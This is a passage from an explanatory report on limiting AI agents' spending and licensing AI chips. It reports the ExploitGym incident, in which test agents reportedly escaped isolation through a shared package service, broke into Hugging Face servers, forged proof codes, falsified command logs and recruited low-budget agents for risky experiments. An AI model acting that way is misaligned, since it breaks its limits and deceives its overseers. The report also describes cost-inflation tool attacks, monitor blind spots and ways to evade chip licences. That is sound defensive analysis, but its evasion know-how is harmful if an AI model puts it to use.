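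An attacker can also be a paying customer. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers a business that offers an agent for a flat subscription fee and itself pays for the model. The customer adds a tool that reports whether some background work has finished, and asks the agent to confirm that it has. The tool's reports are accurate, but other activity keeps the work from finishing, so the agent keeps checking. On one task, the agent made 200 calls instead of five and stopped only because it had reached its cap. The largest increase was with Claude Sonnet 5, which made 94 times as many requests. Across four models and five sets of business tasks, the geometric mean was about 10 times as many.

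Yu and colleagues chose the tasks and simulated the background activity, so their averages don't predict what a typical business would lose. But their runs show that a company can't detect such an attack by checking the agent's results, because every run passed the task's original checks.

Scanning tools and conversations for signs of an attack doesn't work well either. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, monitors that reviewed the agent's output or its whole record flagged fewer than 3% of attacks. Yu and colleagues tested 22 of their tools with five scanners, which flagged none, and four research detectors, the best of which flagged six. Each tool worked as described, and the harm came from how often the agent used it.

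### How a cap turns a large bill into an empty budget

If scanning can't find these attacks, the company needs to limit the resources they can use. Zhou and colleagues found that capping tokens and capping tool calls both limited this use, but the attack still succeeded against most models and used as much of the allowance as it could.

Suppose a compromised tool raises the cost of each of the maintenance agent's tasks to the 60-dollar limit. The first tranche normally pays for about 22 tasks at 18 dollars each. Under attack it pays for only six, with 40 dollars left over, so the agent can't fix the 16 bugs needed to unlock the next 450 dollars. The company has lost no more than it agreed to risk, but it has no working agent for the rest of the month.

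Attacks can drain the reserve too. An employee who thinks the tasks are just difficult might release the 70 dollars set aside for unexpected costs, and one more attacked task would use up most of it. If a serious security hole turns up in the third week, there is no money left to fix it. An attacker who knows about the hole could drain the budget first and exploit the hole afterwards. The employee should therefore find out what used the money before releasing more.

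The enforcement point automatically releases the 30 dollars for a safe shutdown when the working budget runs out, so anyone who can empty the working budget can also trigger this release. If the clean-up then calls the compromised tool, the attack can empty that reserve too. The short list of clean-up operations should therefore exclude outside tools, and ordinary software should carry out the clean-up without reading text from outsiders.

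Besides keeping separate reserves, the company can limit how much it spends on work from each source and release a task's money in stages as the work progresses.

| Defence | Possible setting | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reserves | 70, 30 and 50 dollars, with no transfers between them | Emergency work, shutdown and checks | The working budget |
| Per-source limits | 40 dollars a month for bugs from one outside reporter, and 100 for all outside reporters together | Money for the company's own requests | Tasks from staff that use a compromised tool |
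| Progress checks | 20 dollars per task, 20 more once a test reproduces the bug, and 20 more once the fix passes | The later stages of each task's allowance | Many small tasks, or slow work that still reaches each stage |

The combined limit for outside reporters matters because one person can open several accounts. But a single attacker can use up the 100 dollars and leave honest outside reporters waiting until next month. Reports from known customers could have their own allowance.

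Limits for individual tools need more careful accounting. If a tool's 20,000-token reply stays in the conversation for 30 more calls, rereading it costs $1.80, which a simple ledger would record as model use. The company would have to charge that cost to the tool that sent the reply. It would also need a limit on the whole task, because an attack can spread its cost over several tools.

Progress checks protect the working budget the most in this example. If the attacked tasks never get as far as reproducing the bug, each one costs 20 dollars instead of 60, so the first tranche pays for 20 of them instead of six. But some legitimate tasks will run out of money while the agent is still looking for the fault, and an employee will have to decide whether to continue them.

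### Four checks before each call

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested a set of defences that includes a progress check. Their software runs just before each model call, when it can still prevent that call's cost. It checks the prompt's size, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls the agent has made, and the session's cost so far.

Without these defences, 69 attack sessions cost an average of 82 cents and at most $3.40, while the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost 2.5 cents. One session reportedly read 14,293 times as many tokens as its first call, but this ratio depends heavily on how short the first call was.

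The researchers replayed recordings of 41 attacks against strict, moderate and relaxed versions of the four checks, and every version stopped every attack. A recorded attack can't adapt to a new defence, so they also constructed seven sequences, most designed to stay below the threshold for sudden growth. With a spending limit of 10 cents, the most expensive sequence reached 10.5 cents before the software stopped it. In live tests, the software stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and a provider's size limit blocked the other two first.

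The growth check caused most of the early stops. It raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs. A much simpler rule, a ceiling of 20,000 tokens on any prompt, had no false alarms in those runs and stopped all six kinds of attack in the replays. But it acted later and let through about 26% of the attack, compared with about 5% for a version of the growth check. A small company could reasonably start with the ceiling.

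In one test, software that allowed only five consecutive steps using tools interrupted all 60 legitimate jobs, each of which needed 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers applied the limit only if the conversation was also growing quickly, the software interrupted none of these jobs, and the defences still stopped all 41 recorded attacks.

The next experiment compared two ways of limiting cost on 24 legitimate jobs. Under a fixed cap of 10 cents, the agent finished 13 jobs correctly. When software outside the agent could raise the cap to 13 or 16 cents after verifying progress, the agent finished 22 correctly, and the average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. Neither the model nor a tool could raise the cap by reporting its own progress.

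Some of that improvement must come from the extra money, because the agent could spend up to 60% more. A fixed cap of 16 cents, which the researchers didn't test, might have done as well on these jobs. The argument for the progress check is that it would stop a stalled or attacked job at 10 cents. That is plausible, but the comparison included no attacks.

The same researchers looked for signs of such safeguards in 3,830 public code repositories for connecting agents to tools. They found at least one safeguard in 71 of them, but never found all four together. A company may have its safeguards elsewhere, but it shouldn't assume that a downloaded tool comes with any.

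Deleting old tool replies would also reduce the cost, but it can make agents fail. On tasks that needed earlier information, agents using each of two providers succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases when the software deleted old replies. They succeeded in 10 and 11 of 12 when it replaced them with short summaries of the facts. On a separate set of tasks, keeping the full replies cost 21 to 30% more than summarising them. Ordinary software wrote the summaries, so summarising added no model call that an attacker could exploit.

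### Forged evidence and blocked triggers

Editing the company's tests is the easier way for an agent to game its trigger, but an outsider who wants to release the second tranche usually can't edit them. The outsider might instead forge a passing result from the build server or use the reviewer's stolen account.

The enforcement point can guard against fake messages by requesting the result directly from the build server. If it has to accept messages, each one needs a digital signature made with a key that neither the agent nor any outside tool can read. The signed record should include the code version and a number that the enforcement point issued for that check alone, so that nobody can reuse an old result. Signatures don't protect against a stolen reviewer account, because its signature would be valid. For that case, the company can ask the reviewer to confirm the release through a second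 channel, such as a phone call, while the tranche is still provisional.

An outsider can also keep a trigger from firing, which takes less skill than forging one. If the tranche requires seven days without a fault report, one false report a week will keep 450 dollars locked indefinitely. Truthful information can have the same effect, as the background updates did in OverServe. In one control test, the tool checked only the version that existed when the agent first asked, and the agent stopped normally after 22 calls. An agent that had to wait for the latest version reached its limit after 40 calls.

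The company can tie the trigger to a fixed version and a fixed time. For example, the money could become available on Thursday at noon unless an employee has confirmed a fault in version 3.2 by then. Reports about version 3.3 would wait for the next decision, and unconfirmed reports would have no effect.

### When agents go beyond their limits

The third threat can arise without an outsider. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the open internet.

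METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had set up themselves. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face that would help them fool the software that scored them. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

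The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. A limit that works only if the agent chooses to respect it, such as a line in the prompt, would therefore have failed.

OpenAI had also tried to enforce the separation by running each agent in its own isolated environment. But the agents all installed software through the same internal service, Artifactory, and many used the same credential. They used this service to exchange messages and later to reach the internet. After an earlier break-in, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the paths the agents had exploited. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to pass messages through Artifactory. A company whose sub-agents have separate budgets should check what the sub-agents still share, such as a build server, a package store or an API key.

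Monitoring detected some of the earlier activity but didn't stop it. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signs like this, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. A budget can settle part of this decision beforehand. The maintenance company could freeze all unspent funds whenever an agent tries to reach the ledger or another agent's credentials, and require a named employee to release the money.

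The agents also forged evidence. They worked out how to calculate the codes meant to prove a successful attack, so a correct code no longer proved that one had happened. Some then altered the system that ran their commands so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. METR found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it studied. All the cases it saw were small tests, though it may have missed larger ones. The false entries were in the real transcripts, so storing a log where the agent can't edit it isn't enough if the agent controls the machine that produces the entries.

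Some agents looked for others that had little of their task budget left and persuaded them to run risky experiments for the group. An agent with little budget left has little to lose if an experiment fails, because it was already unlikely to finish its task. The company should therefore check an agent's last ten dollars of work as carefully as its first. It should also give the agent an honest way out of an impossible task. If 5 of the 20 bugs can't be fixed, the agent can meet the requirement of 16 fixes only by cheating, so the trigger should let the reviewer remove bugs that the agent shows to be unfixable.

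In this incident, the isolation failed and the harm came from access to other people's systems, which a dollar cap controls poorly. The incident did not test spending limits, and it offers no comparison with agents that had smaller budgets. The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it did not intend to release. The behavior of the 700 agents is therefore weak evidence of how often a maintenance agent would leave its assigned scope.

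METR's investigation did not cover the whole incident. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information, though METR reports no important removals beyond those it marks. The agreed questions did not cover whether the safeguards were effective or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

### What to measure

Before using the budget with real money, the company can test it with simulated suppliers that keep their own records of every charge. The tester compares these records with the budget, because a faulty ledger could wrongly show that everything was fine. Four measurements cover the main ways the budget can fail.

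The overshoot rate is the share of trials in which the suppliers' charges add up to more than the budget. The tester should also record the largest overshoot, since overshoots of 5 cents and 500 dollars count equally in the rate.

The false refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that the enforcement point rejects. The false release rate is the share of cases with an unmet condition where it releases the money or permission anyway. This differs from the share of releases that are wrong. In the earlier example, the tests passed 10% of unfit work, so the false release rate was 10%, but only 1.2% of releases were wrong because most of the work was fit.

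Idle funds are money the agent can't use even though work is waiting, usually because a reservation is too large or a payment is uncertain. Both the amount and the time it stays locked matter. If 30 dollars of a 400-dollar tranche stay locked for ten days of a thirty-day month, 300 of the 12,000 dollar-days are idle, or 2.5%.

The company needs all four figures from the same version of the system. An enforcement point that rejects everything, for example, has no overshoot and no false releases, but it also stops the agent from doing any work.

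### Six tests

| Test | What the tester does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent spending | Has four sub-agents request 3 dollars each when 5 dollars remain | Exactly one request succeeds |
| Lost reply | Has the supplier take a payment and drop the confirmation | The money stays charged, and a retry causes no second payment |
| Crash | Stops the ledger at a random moment during a payment and restarts it | The ledger still covers every real charge |
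| Stale evidence | Submits a security scan that is 25 hours old, then one that is 23 hours old | The enforcement point rejects the first and accepts the second |
| Expired permission | Uses a 15-minute credential after 16 minutes, then another after 14 | The first attempt fails and the second works |
| Empty reserve | Spends the working budget and the 70 dollars for unexpected costs, then forces a shutdown | The shutdown finishes with its own 30 dollars, and the money for checks is untouched |

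Each test needs cases that should succeed as well as cases that should fail. Without the 23-hour scan, which should be accepted, a system that rejected every scan would pass the test.

The timing should vary at random. In the concurrent test, the four requests might arrive within a millisecond of each other or half a second apart. In the lost-reply test, the confirmation should sometimes arrive a day later, and sometimes the supplier should never have received the request. The payment ledgers described earlier passed crash trials, but those trials assumed the ledgers' history was intact, so the crash test should include restoring an old backup.

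The evidence and permission tests should also cover changes unrelated to age. The tester can submit a fresh result for the wrong version of the code, or withdraw a permission while an installation is running. The tester should also set two machines' clocks three minutes apart, because one machine can then accept a credential that the other rejects as expired.

For the last test, the tester should repeat the shutdown with the 30 dollars already spent. The rented machines should still stop, and a person should get an alarm. If the system draws on the 50 dollars reserved for checks, the reserves aren't separate. The tester can also connect a fake tool that returns very long replies, or one that always reports unfinished work, and measure how much of each reserve is left when the agent stops.

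### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the company runs 50 random trials of the lost-reply test and none fails. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 50 successes in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, and for n trials the general formula is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 trials, the bound is about 5.8%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%.

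| Independent trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 160 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

When there are no failures, 3 divided by the number of trials is a quick and close estimate of the bound. After 160 clean trials, the true rate could still be high enough to produce three or four double payments among 200 payments with lost replies. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the company would need 2,995 clean trials, which is practical with pretend suppliers if each trial takes a few seconds.

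An upper bound on the false-alarm rate is worth calculating even when a test produces no false alarms. In Zhang, Xia and colleagues' main set of 210 ordinary runs, the growth check raised none, which they report as an upper bound of 1.4%. Their other four sets, 840 runs in total, produced two false alarms.

The bound applies only to the kind of trial the tester ran. If the company divides 160 trials among the six tests, each test gets about 27, and the bound for each is about 10.5%. The trials also have to be independent, which is another reason to vary the timing.

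Neither bound limits how often an attacker who chooses the case can succeed. Suppose the ledger fails only when two requests arrive in one particular order, which happens by chance once in 10,000 trials. The company would have only a 1.6% chance of finding this fault in 160 random trials. An attacker who knows about it can produce that order every time, so the failure rate under attack would be 100%.

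The 41 recorded attacks that the four checks stopped have the same limitation. Replaying each one against three versions of the defence gives 123 results but still tests only 41 attacks. Even if they were a random sample, the upper bound on the share of attacks that succeed would be about 7%, and a new attacker has no reason to use one of the recorded attacks.

The company should therefore look for attacks separately from the random trials. It could give an outside tester a week with a copy of the system and a reward for each overshoot or false release. The company should turn every successful attack into a test and repeat it whenever it changes the model, a tool or a supplier. These tests will show whether an old fault has come back, but finding new faults takes a tester who hasn't seen the existing tests.

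## Licensing compute on the chip itself

The company that grants the maintenance agent's budget also controls the machines that enforce it. A government that wants to limit someone else's AI computing has less control, because the owner of a machine can replace its software. Several researchers therefore propose building enforcement into the AI chip. Under offline licensing, the chip counts its own work and stops when it has used up the compute its licence allows. It starts again when the issuer, usually a regulator, supplies a new licence. The chip checks the licence itself, so it doesn't need an internet connection.

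*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing as an option governments could use if the risks from AI grow, or with less trusted chip owners. Licensing could also support export controls, because a smuggled chip would stop working once its licence ran out.

### The 2024 firmware design

Two reports from January 2024 proposed offline licensing in general terms. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, then worked out a minimal version that changes only the firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. Each licence is a small file that specifies a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a licence number. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key stored in its firmware.

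1. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, the firmware looks for an unused licence in the chip's memory.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that its number is higher than any used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example) and that the signature is genuine.
3. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the firmware records its number and then adds the allowance to a meter.
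5. The meter falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and goes back to the first step.

The two actions in the fourth step are ordered so that if the power fails between them, the owner loses a licence but can't use it twice.

Clock cycles are the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. A chip running at 1.7 gigahertz goes through 1.7 billion of them a second, so a 30-day allowance is

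1.7 × 10⁹ × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles

Petrie's sample licence, for 10¹⁵ cycles, would last just under seven days at that speed. He chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track time in use. However, an owner could stretch the 30-day allowance to 42.5 days by slowing the chip to 1.2 gigahertz.

Counting a chip's cycles doesn't show what the chip is doing, because it uses them at the same rate whether it is forecasting the weather or training a language model. The count doesn't show the size of a training run either. If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 10²¹ in 30 days, some 9,600 chips working together would reach 10²⁵ operations in that time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) says the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The same chips would use the same licences if they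 spent the month on 9,600 unrelated small jobs.

A cycle count includes the work of running finished models. Ansari points out that the training thresholds in the EU act and in a revoked US order do not count this work, although a model can become more capable by computing for longer when it answers.

### What the chip already needs to have

Petrie's design relies on three security features. Firmware verification makes the chip reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older signed version that has no licence check. Permanent memory that the owner can't easily rewrite stores the chip's identity and the number of the last licence used.

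According to Nvidia's public documentation, the H100, a widely used AI chip, has the first two. Petrie infers that it also has the third, because the chip must store the lowest permitted firmware version somewhere. He couldn't find out how much of this memory is free.

A chip could record licences in tiny fuses that it can blow but not restore. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of these fuses might be unused, and the number available could determine how long each licence has to last. If each licence used one fuse and 100 were free, monthly licences would last about eight years, weekly ones less than two years and daily ones 100 days. Restarts would use up fuses faster, because the basic design discards the rest of an allowance when the power goes off. A chip that restarted every week would use 52 monthly licences a year.

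A chip without such memory could instead create a request containing a random number each time it starts. The regulator would sign a reply to that request, and an old reply wouldn't match the new number. The owner would then need an answer from the regulator after every restart.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He thought it would probably be simpler to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some chips in 2021, because a licence check doesn't have to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing. He made these estimates without access to the chips' internal designs.

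### Counting operations across many chips

To limit a training run, the hardware has to identify which chips are working together. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a small second processor, called the guarantee processor, to each AI chip or group of chips. It checks the chip's work against a set of rules and can sign a statement that the work complied, without revealing the developer's model or data.

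A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both processors. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the same series, the enclosure wipes the secret keys if someone tries to open it, and it can also blow enough microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. The circuit that does this is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

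In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor. The processor can then add up the operations behind a result, even when thousands of chips contributed. However, a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If B reports a total of 3,000 and A adds that to its own 2,000, A's total is 5,000, although the chips did only 3,000 operations.

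Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each chip and sending the whole log with the data.

| Step | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| B receives A's result and does 1,000 more | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

When a log arrives, the receiving processor adds any new chips and keeps the higher of the two figures for each chip it already lists. The total is then 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

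A developer could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and reloading it as if it were ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest accepting large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has inspected it, or if someone can prove that it existed some months earlier. The resulting delay slows the evasion but doesn't prevent it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take at least 30 months. But ten stages have only nine gaps between them, so the waiting would take 27 months, plus the time for the computing itself.

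Limits on operations also become outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that experts regularly revise the limit, using tests that show when a model has matched earlier performance with fewer operations. Hardware that enforces the limit would therefore need rules that can be updated after it is sold.

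### Making renewal depend on a condition

A compute licence works like a tranche if the issuer will sign the next licence only when an agreed condition is met. *Resourced Authority* (2026) splits this into two processes. A slow online process decides whether to sign a licence with a budget and an expiry, and a fast process on the device measures each use and stops further use at the limit.

Suppose a regulator gives a developer 30-day licences for 10,000 chips. It will renew the licences if every chip has version 7 or later of the rules and auditors receive proof that no training run has exceeded 10²⁵ operations. On day 20, the developer sends the signed counts from the guarantee processors. The auditors confirm the counts by day 25, and the regulator signs the next set of licences. If the counts never arrive, the regulator signs no new licences and the chips stop when their current allowance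 runs out.

The chip checks only the signature, the allowance and the minimum rule version. The auditors judge the rest, so their judgment needs the same protection against old or forged evidence as any other trigger.

An owner could avoid stricter rules by declining to install them. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify the oldest rule version it allows, and that the guarantee processor block the chip if its rules are older. A new rule then takes effect within one licence period, so three-month licences could delay it by up to three months. Shorter periods mean more work for the owner, though a one-way data link could deliver licences automatically to an isolated data centre without letting any information out.

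A licence measured in cycles has no end date, so an owner could save unused licences and keep computing for months after the regulator stops issuing them. A secure clock on the chip would allow licences to expire by date. Without a clock, the regulator could require signed proof that the old licences have been used before issuing more.

### Breaking or evading the licence

The firmware design is vulnerable to anyone with physical access and the right equipment. An attacker can disturb the chip's voltage as it checks the firmware's signature, and an unprotected chip may then accept altered firmware. Petrie replies that frontier training needs thousands of chips, and repeating a delicate attack on all of them would be difficult and expensive. That is plausible for a smuggling ring, but he has no figure for the cost per chip.

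A tamper-resistant enclosure makes a chip harder to tamper with, but how much harder is unknown. Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the top rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for protecting cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably defeat even the best enclosures. AI chips are also harder to seal, because a single chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape.

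*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which would block essential operations unless it detected a current authorization. Disabling any one circuit would therefore not remove the restriction. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need fewer than 400 million, a small share of the transistors on a modern AI chip.

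A stolen signing key would be worse than a single compromised chip, because a thief with the regulator's key could write valid licences for every chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from more than one regulator, such as two out of three. The manufacturer's key needs at least as much protection, since a thief could use it to sign firmware that doesn't check for licences.

Developers may also try to hide a large training run by splitting it among many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists offline licensing among the countermeasures, since every chip in the scheme needs a licence wherever it is. It also describes a companion mechanism that allows fast communication only within approved groups of chips. Neither mechanism affects chips outside the scheme. At the rate assumed earlier, 1,000 such chips would take about 290 days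 to reach 10²⁵ operations.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that ruling out a forbidden use of a finished model would require monitoring nearly all the relevant clusters.

Chips already sold are therefore a serious gap. Petrie proposes a firmware update, which governments could require by law or make a condition of approving future purchases. A chip could then produce a signed report showing that it can no longer run the old firmware. Owners who want to keep buying chips would have a reason to comply, but those who plan to evade the rules would have little reason to. New chips with built-in guarantees would avoid this problem, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that they would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work.

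### Accidental shutdowns and the issuer's power

A licence system can also stop legitimate work by mistake. Suppose 10,000 chips are training one model together, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to renew its licence on time. There is a 63% chance that at least one will stop, which could interrupt the whole job. Storing the next licence on each chip in advance gives the owner time to fix a failed delivery. But if every chip holds a spare 30-day licence, a regulator that stops issuing licences in an emergency may have to wait 60 days for the last chips to stop.

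False alarms from the rules themselves are harder to resolve. A developer whose legitimate work looks like a forbidden training run might have to reveal trade secrets to show that it isn't one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could reproduce the false alarm with a harmless example instead.

Whoever issues the licences gains power over every business that depends on the chips. An issuer could refuse to renew a political opponent's licences, favour domestic companies or demand confidential data in exchange for a licence. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance. Petrie would keep manufacturers out of licensing decisions because they have their own commercial interests. In his design, however, the manufacturer signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key. A government with authority over the manufacturer could therefore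 take over licensing by ordering the manufacturer to replace that key.

Petrie and Aarne would have the guarantee processor accept new rules only if at least *k* of *n* named parties sign them. Licences could work the same way, but raising *k* to make forgery harder also makes renewals easier to block. A forger needs *k* keys, while *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block a renewal by refusing to sign. If two of three parties must sign, forging a licence or blocking a renewal takes two of them, but if all three must sign, any one can shut down the chips.

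Another safeguard is a minimum set of rules that nobody can revoke. Under these rules, a chip without a current licence would slow down instead of stopping, so a hospital could keep its essential systems running. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the permitted speed is hard to choose. If it is too high, losing a licence hardly matters, and if it is too low, the guarantee does little for the owner. Nobody could fix a security flaw in these permanent rules without the owner's cooperation.

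### What exists in late 2026

Systems that report where chips are have progressed much further than systems that can stop them.

| System or measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it stop a chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | In use on more than 100,000 chips | No |
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the US defence bill, not yet law | It doesn't require this |
| Offline licensing through firmware | Published design | Yes |
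| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Published design, with an early prototype that measures power use | Yes, if the rules say so |
| Embedded off-switches | Published design | Yes |

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia software that customers install to monitor their chips, including their location. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot disable a chip and that operators could decline to use it. Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a reported requirement that cloud companies in the region use the software if they want official partner status.

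On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would expand its compliance programmes. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the software will be mandatory for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain how audits would verify a chip's location.

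The Chip Security Act is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 as requiring location verification. The bill's text is less strict, according to a definition quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), which also accepts periodic inspections. Rehman objects that owners who expect an inspection could move the chips beforehand. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026) reports that the bill doesn't force manufacturers to add location tracking or remote shutdown.

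Manufacturers have disputed whether even tracking is practical. In March, an industry association that includes Nvidia called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

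Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The March text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. It limits the department to techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law, which would probably rule out guarantee processors if they are still prototypes then.

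## Deciding who may change the budget, and keeping to it

A chip that needs a new licence every month restrains its owner only while the regulator follows its own conditions. The maintenance agent's budget has the same weakness. The ledger can block spending above 400 dollars, but if one employee can raise the limit to 600 with a click, the real limit is whatever that employee will approve when a deadline is close.

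### Why a sensible issuer gives in

Economists have studied this problem since *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that choosing the best action at every step can lead to a worse result than following a rule. In one of the paper's examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but once houses exist there, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. People who expect the dams build the houses, and the government ends up paying. They would not have built there if they had believed the government would refuse.

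This is called time inconsistency, because the best plan at the start is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out. The government in the example considers all the future effects of each decision, so it isn't short-sighted.

The same thing can happen with a tranche. Suppose the team that assigns the maintenance agent's work is choosing between two plans. A set of bug fixes costs 400 dollars and is worth 600 to the company. A rewrite of the billing software costs 600 dollars and is worth 750 when finished, but only 300 if the agent has to stop after spending 400.

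| Plan | Value of the work | Cost | Net gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | $600 | $400 | $200 |
| Rewrite, with a 200-dollar top-up | $750 | $600 | $150 |
| Rewrite, with no top-up | $300 | $400 | –$100 |

The company is best off with the bug fixes. But once the agent has spent 400 dollars on the rewrite, another 200 dollars adds 450 dollars of value, so a manager who judges the request on its merits will pay. A team that cares about the finished work and not about the bill will therefore choose the rewrite if it is confident enough of a top-up. If q is the probability of getting one, the rewrite looks better to the team when

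750q + 300(1 − q) > 600

which means q has to be more than two-thirds.

*The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) defines a budget's softness by this kind of expectation. Kornai studied firms in Hungary, Yugoslavia and China that could spend more than they earned because the state was likely to cover the difference. The more likely a rescue seemed, the softer the budget. His later study, *Soft budget constraint*, adds that single bailouts do not by themselves create the problem. In the example, a team that has seen the company approve one request in three would choose the bug fixes, while a team that has seen it approve three in four would choose the rewrite.

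Restoring a firm limit is expensive at first. With the rewrite half done, refusing the top-up leaves the company 250 dollars worse off than paying. If the team responds by choosing bug fixes from then on, the company gains 50 dollars a month and recovers the loss in five months, so a manager who expects to change jobs in three months has little reason to refuse.

Kydland and Prescott express the general point with two periods. Let π₂ be the issuer's later decision, x₁ and x₂ the team's early and late choices, and S the overall result. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the team makes those choices. An issuer who decides only when the second period arrives leaves out the term

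(∂X₁/∂π₂) · (∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁))

The first factor is how much the expected later decision changes the team's early choice. The second is how much that early choice affects the result, both directly and through later choices. If either factor is zero, deciding case by case does no harm.

An agent that starts each month without any record of the last one may have little reason to expect a top-up, though the people who choose its tasks can still expect one. If the agent keeps notes between sessions and reads in them that its last two requests succeeded, it can come to expect a top-up too, so the company should keep the history of top-ups out of those notes.

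Twenty ordinary tasks can easily cost more than 400 dollars, so an overrun doesn't prove that anyone was counting on a rescue. The company can tell bad luck from a gamble by recording the expected cost before work starts. A job estimated at 380 dollars that reaches 430 could draw on the reserve for unexpected costs, but the rewrite couldn't, because its estimate was 600 dollars from the start.

The issuer can also be tempted to keep money it has promised. Kydland and Prescott's second example is patents. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but a government that always allowed copying would give inventors little reason to invent. Similarly, once an outside firm's agent has finished the job, the company gains by finding a reason to withhold the 450-dollar tranche. The rule for changes should therefore forbid the issuer to withdraw money once its trigger has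 been met, and holding the money in escrow makes that promise easier to believe.

### Five rules for changing the terms

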